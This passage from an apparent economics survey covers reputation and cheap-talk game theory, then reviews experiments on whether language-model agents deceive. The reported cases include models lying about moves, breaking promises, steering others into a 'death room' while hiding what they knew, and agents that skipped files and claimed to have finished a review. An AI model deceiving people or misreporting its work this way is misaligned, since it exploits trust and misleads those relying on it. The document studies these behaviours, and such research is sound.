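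The buyer's suspicion makes the tactic less profitable. If the probability that the adviser is honest is only 0.3, a hostile adviser tells the truth 3/7 of the time on the first occasion. A true recommendation raises the buyer's belief to 1/2, and the buyer then follows the second recommendation one time in five. The hostile adviser earns 1 on average, compared with 9 in the earlier case.

In the earlier section on limited reasoning, a receiver misread four true messages as evidence of honesty. The buyer here does not make that mistake but still loses 10 to some advisers.

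This hostile adviser gains by waiting only if the second stake is more than twice the first, because waiting means giving up a gain of 1 and accepting a loss of 1. So if a buyer already tends to trust the adviser, starts small and keeps each new stake below twice the last, a hostile adviser has no reason to wait and reveals itself on the first and smallest purchase. But this protection works only if telling the truth hurts the adviser. A merely greedy adviser loses nothing by being truthful, so it will wait for any larger stake it is sure enough to reach. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) saw this danger on eBay, where sellers could build a reputation quickly, intending to cash it out.

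### What a 1% chance of honesty can do

The honesty condition also assumes there is always a chance of another round. If both sides know the relationship ends after 100 rounds, the sender has nothing to lose in the last one, so it lies. The receiver expects this and ignores the last message whatever has happened before. The sender then has nothing to lose by lying in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

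Reinhard Selten found the same problem in a game about a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. In the 20-market version in *Reputation and Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 2006), the backward argument implies that the store never fights an entrant, even though fighting the first seems an obvious way to deter the other 19. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) added a small amount of doubt about the store's payoffs, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts took a similar approach the same year. If the store might be of a type that likes fighting, an ordinary store has a reason to imitate that type.

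A small share of honest senders can keep strategic senders truthful for most of a repeated game. Suppose 1% of senders are *honest types*, which always tell the truth whatever their incentives, and the rest are strategic. The receiver acts on a message if it thinks the message is at least 50% likely to be true. The stakes are the same in all 100 rounds, the sender doesn't discount the future, and the receiver learns whether a message was true only if it acts on it. In equilibrium, every sender tells the truth for the first 93 rounds, and the receiver believes every message in those rounds.

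Strategic senders behave this honestly, however much a lie earns, because a sender that lies early loses everything that follows and could have told the same lie later. In round 94, about 36% of strategic senders lie. After that, the receiver sometimes refuses to listen, and each further true message it acts on doubles the probability it assigns to the sender being honest. That probability reaches 1/2 just before the last round. In the last round, all remaining strategic senders lie. If the receiver had been certain from the start that the sender was strategic, it would not have believed any message.

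Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result for a patient player that faces a series of short-lived opponents. The main step uses only Bayes' rule. Let $\mu$ be the receivers' belief that the sender is the honest type, and let $\pi$ be the probability they give to the next message being true. The honest type tells the truth for certain, so after a true message their belief becomes

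$$\mu' = \frac{\mu}{\pi}.$$

If receivers thought a message was less than 50% likely to be true and it turns out to be true, their belief that the sender is honest more than doubles. Starting from 1%, this can happen at most six times, because a seventh doubling would take the belief above 100%. Manea gives the general limit as $\ln\mu/\ln\pi$, where $\mu$ is the initial belief and $\pi$ is the threshold below which receivers distrust a message. If receivers act only on messages they think are at least 2/3 likely to be true, there can be at most 11 rounds of distrust. With the 50% threshold, lowering the initial belief to one in a million raises the limit only to 19.

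A sender that always tells the truth will therefore be disbelieved in at most six rounds, which in the worst case are the first six. If being believed is worth 1 per round and being ignored is worth 0, the sender's average payoff is at least $\delta^6$, which is 0.94 when $\delta = 0.99$ but only 0.53 when $\delta = 0.9$. Endless babbling is no longer an equilibrium for a patient sender, since it could do better by telling the truth until receivers believed it.

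The theorem guarantees the sender's payoff but not its honesty. A hostile adviser gains nothing when a buyer believes the truth, so the option of building a reputation for honesty is worthless to it. The theorem also requires receivers to check the messages they ignored. A buyer that refuses an item may never learn that it was good, and then the buyer's belief can't double. Finally, the theorem assumes that receivers care only about the present. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* shows that the guarantee is usually weaker if the receiver is patient too.

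### Reputations that wear away

Suppose 10% of customer reviews are wrong, so even an honest seller gets some bad ones. If buyers expect strategic sellers to be just as truthful, a bad review doesn't change their opinion of a seller, because both types get bad reviews equally often. A strategic seller could then lie without hurting its reputation. But if it does lie, it gets more bad reviews than an honest seller would, and buyers eventually notice.

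Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that with noisy public monitoring nobody can permanently keep a reputation for behavior that wouldn't be an equilibrium if everyone knew their type. An example is honesty by a seller who always wants a sale. The result concerns the very long run, and the reputation can decline slowly. If a strategic seller lies in 5% of its messages, 14% of its reviews are bad, compared with 10% for an honest seller. Buyers who begin 99% sure that this seller is the honest type would typically need about 570 reviews before their belief fell to 50%.

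The earlier guarantee still holds because a patient seller earns most of its payoff before its reputation disappears. This is less reassuring for buyers, because the seller that loses its reputation is one they have trusted for hundreds of rounds.

### When a good name requires bad advice

Concern for its reputation can make a sender more truthful, at least for a while, but it can also lead the sender to lie. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but may lie to avoid looking biased.

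Suppose a company asks an agent how much of a contract with a software vendor to renew. Either full renewal or none will turn out to have been right, with equal probability, and the adviser's private evidence is correct 75% of the time. The company thinks the adviser is equally likely to be unbiased or to favor the vendor. An unbiased adviser reports its evidence, and a biased one always says "renew". After the advice and the outcome, the company's belief that the adviser is unbiased moves from 50% to the following levels:

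| Advice | What was right | Belief that the adviser is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| "Renew" | Renewing | 43% |
| "Renew" | Not renewing | 20% |
| "Don't renew" | Either | 100% |

An unbiased adviser that recommends renewal loses credibility even if it turns out to be right, but if it says "don't renew" and is wrong, it has perfect credibility. It cares about its credibility only because it wants the company to follow its good advice next time.

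With Morris's payoffs, where losses are squared errors, the unbiased adviser in this example tells the truth as long as the next decision matters no more than about 12 times as much as this one. Above that, it would rather protect its reputation, so no equilibrium has it always telling the truth. Morris proves that if the next decision matters enough, the first advice contains no information at all. Every adviser then says "don't renew", so the advice doesn't reveal whether the adviser is biased either.

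Reputation also has benefits in this model, since biased advisers may give less biased advice to protect their names, and the company may learn which kind of adviser it has. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm depends on the stakes. The problem also depends on the company knowing the direction of the possible bias. If it instead feared a hostile adviser that wanted the wrong decision every time, telling the truth wouldn't make an adviser look bad. The problem also need not arise if the adviser can later prove what its evidence was.

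Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, show that the damage can be total. Motorists decide one after another whether to hire the same mechanic, and each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine. Suppose a motorist gains 1 from the right repair, loses 2 from the wrong one, and gets 0 by going elsewhere. A good mechanic has the same preferences as the motorist, and a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic made but not which ones the cars needed.

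Suppose there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. Good mechanics replace half of all engines, so each new engine doubles the odds that this one is bad. After eight in a row, the probability is 72% and nobody will hire him. So if a patient good mechanic has replaced seven in a row and the next car needs an engine, he has a strong reason to do a tune-up instead, which proves he isn't bad. But the eighth motorist expects this and has no use for a mechanic who does tune-ups whatever the car needs, so she doesn't hire him. Seven engines in a row are now enough to ruin him, which gives him the same reason to do the wrong repair after six, and so on. As the good mechanic becomes more patient, his best equilibrium payoff falls to zero, even though he would prefer to do every repair correctly.

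Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, trace this to two features. Customers can stay away, which leaves the mechanic no chance to show he is honest, and every way of doing the job well sometimes looks like the work of a bad mechanic. An AI agent that reviews code for security flaws could be in this position if clients see how many flaws it reports but can't tell which are real. Adding mechanics who always do the right repair doesn't help much unless they far outnumber the bad ones. Ely and Välimäki find that the loss is avoidable if the customers also have long-run interests. The owner of a fleet of cars might accept one risky repair to learn about a mechanic they could use for years.

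### Starting again under a new name

A punished liar may come back as someone else. In the honesty condition, the sender then loses only the difference between an established name and a new one. If $D$ is the total value of that difference, measured from the next round, the condition becomes

$$G \le d\,\delta D.$$

With $G = 5$ and $\delta$ close to 1, deterring lies requires an established name to be worth at least 5 more than a new one if receivers catch every lie, and at least 25 more if they catch one in five. If receivers treat newcomers as well as established senders, the difference $D$ is zero and nothing deters lying.

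*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models a large population whose members meet at random. In each meeting, both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. Each round, newcomers replace a share $\alpha$ of the players. When nobody can change names, players can cheat anyone who misbehaved in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. This keeps nearly everyone honest, and the average payoff is close to 1.

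When names are free, one remedy is for everyone to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. A single malicious player or accidental mistake then ruins the whole community. A sturdier remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. That makes a fresh name unattractive. The average payoff with this arrangement is about

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

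or 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes no equilibrium does noticeably better. Some mistreatment of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable as long as a cheat can pass for one of them.

An entry fee can replace the dues, but a single fee rarely suits everyone. If money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, for example, the fee would have to be about 100 to stop a rich player from cheating for an extra 1 and then buying a new name. A poor player who expects to stay for ten rounds can earn only 10, so it would not join.

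Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one identifier per community, with no replacements. An intermediary checks that the person hasn't had one before and signs the new identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a *blind signature*. Other members can then follow the identifier's record without learning whose it is. People without one arouse suspicion, so honest members have a reason to get one. The system still fails if people lend their identities to others.

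### Reputation in place of commitment

A sender that can't bind itself to a reporting rule might follow one anyway to protect its reputation. The seller in the persuasion example had 100 items, 40 of them good. It sold 40 by committing to honesty and 60 by committing to label a third of its bad items as good.

*Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) shows that reputation alone gets a patient seller only 40 sales, even if buyers discover every lie. To mislabel exactly a third of the bad items, the seller has to be willing both to lie and to tell the truth about a bad item, so each lie must bring a punishment that cancels its gain. The seller makes 20 extra sales by lying but loses the same number while buyers ignore it. An honest seller avoids this loss because it never triggers the punishment.

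Noisy reviews make even honesty expensive. If a review is correct with probability $r$, an honest seller sometimes gets a bad review for a good item, and buyers must punish it or dishonest sellers would have the same excuse. The seller's average payoff falls to

$$0.4\left(1-\frac{1-r}{r}\right)$$

per item. That is equivalent to about 36 sales out of 100 when 90% of reviews are correct, and 27 when 75% are.

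One solution is to make the random choice checkable afterward. In Best and Quigley's version, the seller shakes a coin in a cup and looks at it before learning the item's quality. The buyer sees the coin only after deciding whether to buy. The seller here could use a die instead, with the rule that it may call a bad item "good" only if it rolled a 1 or a 2. Later buyers can see whether each lie followed a 1 or a 2, and they punish only the lies that didn't. If reviews are accurate, the seller gets its full 60 sales without anyone enforcing a contract. Two software agents could do the same with standard cryptography, by combining a secret number from the seller with a random number from the buyer and revealing the seller's number after the sale.

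The other solution is to give buyers less information. A *review aggregator* shows only whether the seller's current rating is good or bad. After a long run of sales, it counts the bad reviews, and if there are too many, it gives the seller a bad rating for a fixed period. Buyers don't know when the next count is due. If they did, they would ignore the seller whenever it had so few bad reviews that it could safely lie until the count. Instead, they respond to the seller's average behavior. A patient seller can then get close to its commitment payoff even with noisy reviews, because counting over many sales makes unfair punishment rare.

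Evidence from American finance gives some support to the idea that publishing summaries of advisers' recommendations helps keep them honest. In 2002, an industry body began requiring brokerages to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. Best and Quigley report that the share of "buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42%, and that prices responded more strongly to those that remained.

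In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) show that a sender can get close to the commitment payoff without any such device. They assume a small chance that the sender is of a type that lies at a fixed, moderate rate. A strategic sender imitates this type. A true report raises the sender's reputation and a lie lowers it, and these changes can make the sender willing to do either without a harmful breakdown in communication. The sender generally lies more as its reputation improves. When its reputation is very high, it lies at every opportunity and the receiver still believes it. A very patient sender earns nearly as much as it would if it could commit to the imitated type's rule. However, receivers must think such a type possible, and for any given level of patience, a rule too close to the ideal one is a poor choice to imitate.

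### Agents that can be copied, reset and updated

In these models, a sender has one body, one name, one memory and a fixed type. AI agents can break each of these assumptions, but that doesn't always make them less honest.

When many copies of an agent share one record, a lie by one copy puts the income of all of them at risk. Suppose there are 1,000 copies with $G = 5$, $V = 1$ and $\delta = 1/2$, and receivers catch one lie in five and then stop trusting every copy. An agent with no copies would lie under these conditions, but a copy that cares about the whole group's income won't, because the group would gain 5 and lose 200 on average. If all the copies lie in the same round, before anyone can react, they gain 5,000 and lose only 1,000. A shared record therefore deters isolated lies much better than coordinated ones, and receivers need some way to warn each other quickly or limit how much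 all the copies can do at once.

Agents can change names, as in the case Friedman and Resnick studied, but an operator can also register thousands of agents as easily as one. An identifier limited to one per person would therefore have to belong to the operator rather than the agent. Otherwise the operator could let one agent cheat and then move its business to another.

Resetting an agent's memory can weaken the incentive to be honest. A receiver that forgets each conversation can't punish a lie later unless someone keeps an external record. A sender that forgets can still have a reputation, because others remember, but it may not care about it. An agent that aims only to do well in its present task places no value on future payoffs (a discount factor of zero), even if its operator expects to be in business for decades. The operator's concern for the future keeps the agent honest only if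 training or instructions make the agent give weight to the operator's future payoffs.

An update may change an agent's type without changing its name or record. Suppose a long clean record has made receivers 99% sure that an agent is honest. If they think there is a 10% chance that an update has replaced it with an agent drawn at random from a population in which 1% are honest, their belief drops to 89%. This renewed doubt can be useful. In the lecture *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) describes a model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson in which a firm is either competent or inept and its type is sometimes redrawn. If types never change, competent firms don't keep making an effort in the equilibria the lecture considers, because a firm with an excellent record could stop trying without much damage. If types change every round, past quality doesn't predict future quality, so effort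 is again pointless. If types change only sometimes, customers never become quite sure of a firm's type, and a competent firm may keep making an effort if the cost is low enough.

In a version of this model where new firms can buy the names of old ones, competent newcomers tend to buy average reputations and improve them. Inept ones buy either poor reputations or excellent ones, which they then run down. So if customers can't tell when an agent's owner or underlying model has changed, its perfect record is weak evidence that its next message will be honest.

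## Do language-model agents deceive when it pays?

Game theory predicts whether a sender will lie based on what the sender could gain or lose by lying and what the receiver knows. Experimenters can set these conditions for a language model and then compare its messages with its moves, as several groups did in 2025 and 2026. The models could react to earlier rounds of a game, but the groups retrained them only in one test of honesty training.

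Most of these studies count statements that don't match what the agent later does. A mismatch doesn't establish profitable deception, because the agent may have changed its mind, the receiver may not have believed the statement, or the agent may have gained nothing even if the receiver believed it. The studies often call the mismatch itself "deception", so their reported deception rates are hard to compare with each other or with the theory.

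### Saying one move and playing another

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, had eight models play games with two players and two actions, A and B. The model privately chose an action and wrote the other player any message it liked, and then the other player chose. In Matching Pennies, the main game, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Taylor and Bergen called a trial deceptive if the message named one action and the model had chosen the other. They ran each condition 144 times, with these results:

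| Model | Matching Pennies | Other player has already moved | All payoffs are zero | Prompt says lying is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5% | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 22% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 28% | 9% | 7% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
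| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 17% | 22% | 40% |

Five of the models lied much more when a lie could affect the result, as theory suggests, but most still lied less often than it suggests. In a game of pure conflict, messages should carry no information. If every message names a move, half of them must be false, because an opponent could exploit any other rate. Only Llama 3 70B came close to half. The others may have given away less than the table implies, since Taylor and Bergen didn't count vague messages as deceptive.

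The models also misstated their moves in Stag Hunt, where both players do best if both choose the risky action. In 164 of 172 misstatements, the model announced the risky action and then chose the safe one. Only Claude Opus lied significantly less in Stag Hunt than in Matching Pennies.

Taylor and Bergen also report that better reasoners deceived more, but the evidence for this is weak. They compared each model's score on a mathematics benchmark with how much more it lied when lying could help than when it couldn't. One of three correlations was significant, at 0.806 with seven models. The correlation between the mathematics scores and the lying rate in Matching Pennies, calculated from their counts, is about 0.54, which could easily be chance with so few models.

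### Broken promises and changed plans

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. Each model read in its prompt what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose its actual move. The models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

The models hadn't written these announcements, though. Suppose an agent ignored its own assigned announcement and chose its move only from the payoffs and what the others had announced. If each possible announcement comes up equally often, this agent deviates half the time in the three games with two actions and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six actions, for an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly that rate at every group size. So the rates may be high mostly because models give little weight to a sentence in the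 prompt. A second model rated the written reasoning in 20,428 of these cases and also found that most models usually showed little awareness of breaking a promise.

A later study by most of the same researchers, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made an announcement and then acted. The study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, with 20 trials per condition.

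Each model's honesty varied by game. Claude never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so the players' interests largely coincide. It broke its word 61.9% of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where each agent wants somebody else to bear a cost. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% in the effort game to 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma, where friends split a bill and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. This pattern roughly fits cheap-talk theory, which predicts more truthful communication when interests overlap more.

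The private plans help to separate lies from changes of mind, which would otherwise be impossible to tell apart. Where models broke their word most often, over 90% of the broken announcements contradicted a plan the agent had already written down. For GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the figure was only 4.5%. However, a written plan isn't a perfect record of what a model was going to do.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) placed 20 copies of GPT-5 mini on a network, where the agents built industry and arms, attacked their neighbors and used up a shared biosphere. Each agent could announce whether it would attack next turn, and whom. About 18,700 announcements could be matched with actions. The action differed from the announcement 44% of the time when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% when it permitted lying. Some of these mismatches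 were probably not lies, but changes of plan made when neighbors' forces changed.

Most of the mismatches were threats that agents didn't carry out or attacks on a different neighbor from the one they had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2% of cases, although this seems the lie most likely to catch a target unprepared. Permission to lie hardly affected how often they did this.

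In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents each get 20 tokens per round and state how much they will give to a common pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each token given returns only 0.32 to the giver. If everyone gives everything, each agent earns 32 tokens. An agent that promises 20 and gives nothing earns 45.6 if the others give all 20 as promised. In a single round, theory predicts that a selfish agent will give nothing, whatever it has said.

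Seyedin and colleagues tested six models, with five trials of 20 rounds in each setup. They counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or by more than a quarter of the promised amount. Qwen Plus broke about 19 of its 143 explicit promises (13.3%), and the other models' rates were far lower. Grok 3 contributed in only 16% of rounds when there were no messages and no manager, but it rarely misstated its intentions. A selfish player could have gained more by lying than any of the models did.

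In some versions of the game, one agent, the manager, could punish other agents. Each token the manager spent took three from its target, so spending five was enough to make free-riding unprofitable. Grok then contributed in every round. Qwen contributed more often too, but 13 to 33% of its promises were still false. When punishment became anonymous, deception rose from zero to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok. Anonymity doesn't change the size of the fine, so the fine alone doesn't explain the increase. The increase may just be noise, because there were only five trials per setup and no estimate of the variation between them.

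Agents could also offer each other favors for votes in elections for manager. Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace, which is about what one would expect when nobody can enforce a deal.

### Did anyone believe the message?

GPT-5.2's broken promises in the Diner's Dilemma look much like babbling, and there is little sign that they misled anyone. The agents announced one dish and ordered another almost every time, and they rated their trust in each other at 1.0 to 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. All five ordered the expensive dish and earned exactly what they would have in an equilibrium without messages.

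In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) observed receivers more directly and tested newer models. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent scores 2 for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing it with one other, 0 for sharing it with more, and −1 for entering the death room. One agent knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone does. Eight models each played the informed agent 49 times in each version of the game, for 392 runs per version.

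If everyone believed a warning, the four agents could spread over three food rooms and earn 1.5 each on average. If the informed agent keeps quiet and the agents spread over all four rooms, it earns 2 and one of the others loses 1. Deception therefore earns the informed agent 0.5 more on average, but reduces the others' combined earnings by more than that.

The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of runs, though no prompt told it to deceive. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run, and GPT-5.6 Terra in only 6%. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include silence. In the basic game, they classified only one run as containing a false statement about a room or about the agent's own knowledge. Opus and Fable usually proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok usually said nothing or went along with a plan that sent someone there. Suggesting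 a room is deceptive by Sobel's test, though not a lie, if a warning would have brought the receiver closer to the truth.

These results don't show deception rising steadily with ability either. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the most capable model, Sol, was deceptive in 90% of runs, but the middle model, Terra, was the most honest of all eight models.

Honest warnings often failed. When the informed agent named the death room, at least one other agent still entered it in 81% of runs, compared with 95% of the other runs. Among agents that received an honest warning, 44% of those that openly doubted it entered the death room, compared with 21% of the others. Their doubt was understandable, since they had no reason to think anyone knew where the danger was, and an agent that wanted a room to itself could have invented the warning.

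In hypergame terms, the uninformed agents thought they were playing a game in which no one was informed. Casey and colleagues corrected this in a second version by telling every agent that one of them knew which room was the death room, without saying who it was. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to zero for Sol and from 100% to 18% for Opus. When the informed agent was honest, someone entered the death room in only one of 229 runs. But explicit lies became more common. Informed agents made false statements in 42 runs, and in 39 of these they denied having the information.

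Bhandary and colleagues tested whether a record of past honesty would help by showing some agents a summary of how often each neighbor's announcements had matched its actions. With these summaries, 54% of the biosphere survived, compared with 40% without them, when the prompt gave no permission to lie. When the prompt did give permission, the figures were 61% and 46%. The overall rate of mismatches hardly changed, though agents broke promises of peace less often. The agents may have used the records to decide whom to believe, which would help them even if their neighbors were no more honest. This is a guess, because the study didn't measure the agents' beliefs.

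### Did the deceiver gain?

Agents can break their promises and still all do well. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick broke its promises as often as GPT-5.2 did, but it did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Its groups earned 2.99 per agent, while GPT-5.2's earned 2.00.

Groups that mixed models provide better evidence of exploitation. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk. In these groups, Shi and colleagues found payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An agent that neither honors its announcements nor expects others to honor theirs can easily exploit one that does both.

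In the basic Four Bridges game, deception helped the informed agent surprisingly little. That agent got a food room to itself in 91% of runs, and the rate varied little with what it had said. Its warnings seldom changed the others' choices enough for it to lose the room. The models therefore often deceived when they would have done almost as well by being honest.

A follow-up experiment suggests that deception benefits the deceiver when receivers are more trusting. Casey and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and three copies of Gemma 4 31B as the others. Without intervention, Qwen was deceptive in 86% of 49 runs. The researchers then pushed its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, a technique called *activation steering*. At the highest steering strength, deception fell to zero and none of the Gemma agents entered the death room, but Qwen's chance of having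 a food room to itself fell from 80% to 27%. Training Qwen to be honest, instead of steering it, reduced deception to 6% and its chance of having a food room to itself to 37%. Part of the loss may have occurred because Gemma responded faster and claimed rooms first.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found no reliable gain from deception. They ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which hidden "impostors" kill crewmates and the group votes to eject suspects. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2. A second model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the deceptive speech as *equivocation*, meaning vague or evasive language, and 2.2% as false statements. None of the types of deception predicted who won.

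The equivocation figure may overstate how often the impostors deceived. About 98% of their utterances were directives, such as suggestions about where to go next, which are neither true nor false. Gemini also had no category for honest statements, so it may have counted harmless vagueness as deception. The impostors' speech still fits a pooling equilibrium, because crewmates talked in much the same way, using directives 99% of the time.

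### Cooperation that theory doesn't expect

Messages can also make agents more cooperative. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had 19,200 pairs of agents each play ten rounds of one of four games. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Half of the pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before each round. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

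Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents cooperated more often with messages, in 72.3% of rounds compared with 42.2% without. In a single game, defecting is better whatever the other agent does, so in theory messages shouldn't change what the agents do. But these agents played repeatedly and didn't know when the game would end. With payoffs of 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if $\delta$ is at least 1/2. Messages could help patient agents settle on that equilibrium.

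The agents' behavior without messages suggests a less strategic explanation. Over 90% of Qwen agents and over 80% of Granite agents switched actions after every round, even in Harmony, a game where one action is best whatever the other agent does. An agent that alternates there isn't responding to incentives, and anything that breaks the habit will make it look more rational. Qwen and Granite also account for most of the average effect. Still, Falcon and Gemma cooperated about 10 percentage points more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they could talk.

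Lorè and colleagues tested whether the content of the messages mattered by replaying decisions with different text in the prompt. A real message from the partner reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points, while unrelated sentences about the sky and grass reduced it by 7.4. For the other three models, the real message reduced switching barely more than the unrelated text, or no more at all. But when they presented the unrelated text as a message from the partner, play became less steady in every model, so the models' play did depend on what their partners wrote.

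This replay is close to Sobel's test for deception, but the study doesn't report whether the original messages were true. Its measures would not show whether agents promised to cooperate and then defected. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) is an earlier study of the Prisoner's Dilemma alone. Its prompt told agents to treat their partner's messages cautiously, but messages still made play more stable in most cases.

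Seyedin and colleagues also found more cooperation when agents could talk. Without a manager, agents contributed something in 59% of decisions with no messages, 70% with only private messages, and 92% with public ones. The models mostly kept their public promises, so believing those promises was usually a good policy.

### Roles, small models and games

The studies measured quite different things:

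| Study | Statement compared with action | Receiver's belief | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Bergen | Yes | No | No |
| Shi and colleagues, one-shot games | Yes, for assigned statements | No | Calculated as if others kept their word |
| Shi and colleagues, repeated games | Yes, with a private plan | Trust scores | Payoffs |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Yes | No | Survival of the whole group |
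| Seyedin and colleagues | Yes | No | Earnings, but not for each lie |
| Casey and colleagues | Partly, along with silence and suggestions | Voiced doubt and choice of room | Who got which room |
| Milkowski and Weninger | No, a model labeled the language | No | Wins |
| Lorè and colleagues | No | Effect of messages on next move | Payoffs |

Instructions explain some of the deception. Milkowski and Weninger assigned the role of impostor, which requires deception to play well. The other prompts didn't ask for lies, but several told the agent to maximize its own earnings, and Casey and colleagues also told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. These experiments are therefore better evidence of what a model will do when given a selfish goal than of whether it is selfish. That evidence is still useful because a company's bargaining agent will have a similar goal. Small changes in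 wording also matter. In Taylor and Bergen's game, a reminder that lying is wrong eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's lies but only reduced Llama 3 70B's rate of lying from 49% to 40%.

Several results come from small or old models. Lorè and Heydari justify using small models by arguing that they are cheap to deploy and especially unstable, which makes them a hard test for communication. But a remedy for mechanical alternation may not help a model that doesn't alternate. Models also differed in the advisor benchmark described earlier, where only the reasoning models could name the equilibrium's intervals when given a hint. Four Bridges provides the best evidence about recent frontier models, and it shows that their behavior varies too much for an average to describe any one of them.

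Models may also deceive because they think they are playing a game in which bluffing is acceptable. Casey and colleagues added a sentence telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Opus 5's deception rate changed much, falling from 100% to 76%. The other models may have been indifferent to the harm or never believed it was real. The researchers argue that models that suspect a test will deceive less, which would make the measured rates too low. But they acknowledge that models that think they are playing a game may care less about the consequences, and the experiment can't show which of these opposing effects is larger.

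Testing agents on ordinary work, without a score or an opponent, avoids part of this problem. Smyth and colleagues, cited by Casey and colleagues, asked agents to review a set of files. In most runs the agents skipped some files, and in most of those runs they claimed to have finished the review or hid the omission.

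## Do learning and selection favor deceivers?

In most of those experiments, nobody selected the models for winning. Outside the laboratory, developers retrain agents, customers drop the ones that do badly, and some agents rewrite their own instructions after a failure. If deceivers earn more, each of these processes could spread deception without anyone intending it. Evolutionary game theory models such processes. It assumes that strategies that earn more become more common, so agents don't have to reason about each other.

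In the standard model, *replicator dynamics*, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. If $x_i$ is the share that uses strategy $i$, $\pi_i$ is what that strategy earns and $\bar\pi$ is the population's average, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(\pi_i - \bar\pi).$$

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if a population that uses it can resist any small group of invaders. Strategy $s$ is stable if, for every alternative $t$, either $E(s,s) > E(t,s)$, or $E(s,s) = E(t,s)$ and $E(s,t) > E(t,t)$, where $E(s,t)$ is what $s$ earns against $t$. When senders and receivers form separate populations, stability requires each side's strategy to be the only best reply to the other's. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, warn that a strategy's stability doesn't show that evolution is likely to produce it.

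### Liars and believers in a coin toss

In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari (2025) study a game of pure conflict. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely. A receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins if it guesses the result correctly, and otherwise the sender wins.

Let $x$ be the share of senders who lie and $y$ the share of receivers who believe. Let $S$ be the difference between winning and losing for a sender, and $R$ the same difference for a receiver. A liar wins with probability $y$ and a truth-teller with probability $1-y$, so lying earns $S(2y-1)$ more than telling the truth. Apart from a constant that sets the overall speed, the replicator equations are

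$$\frac{dx}{dt} = S\,x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -R\,y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

Lying spreads when more than half of receivers believe, and belief spreads when fewer than half of senders lie.

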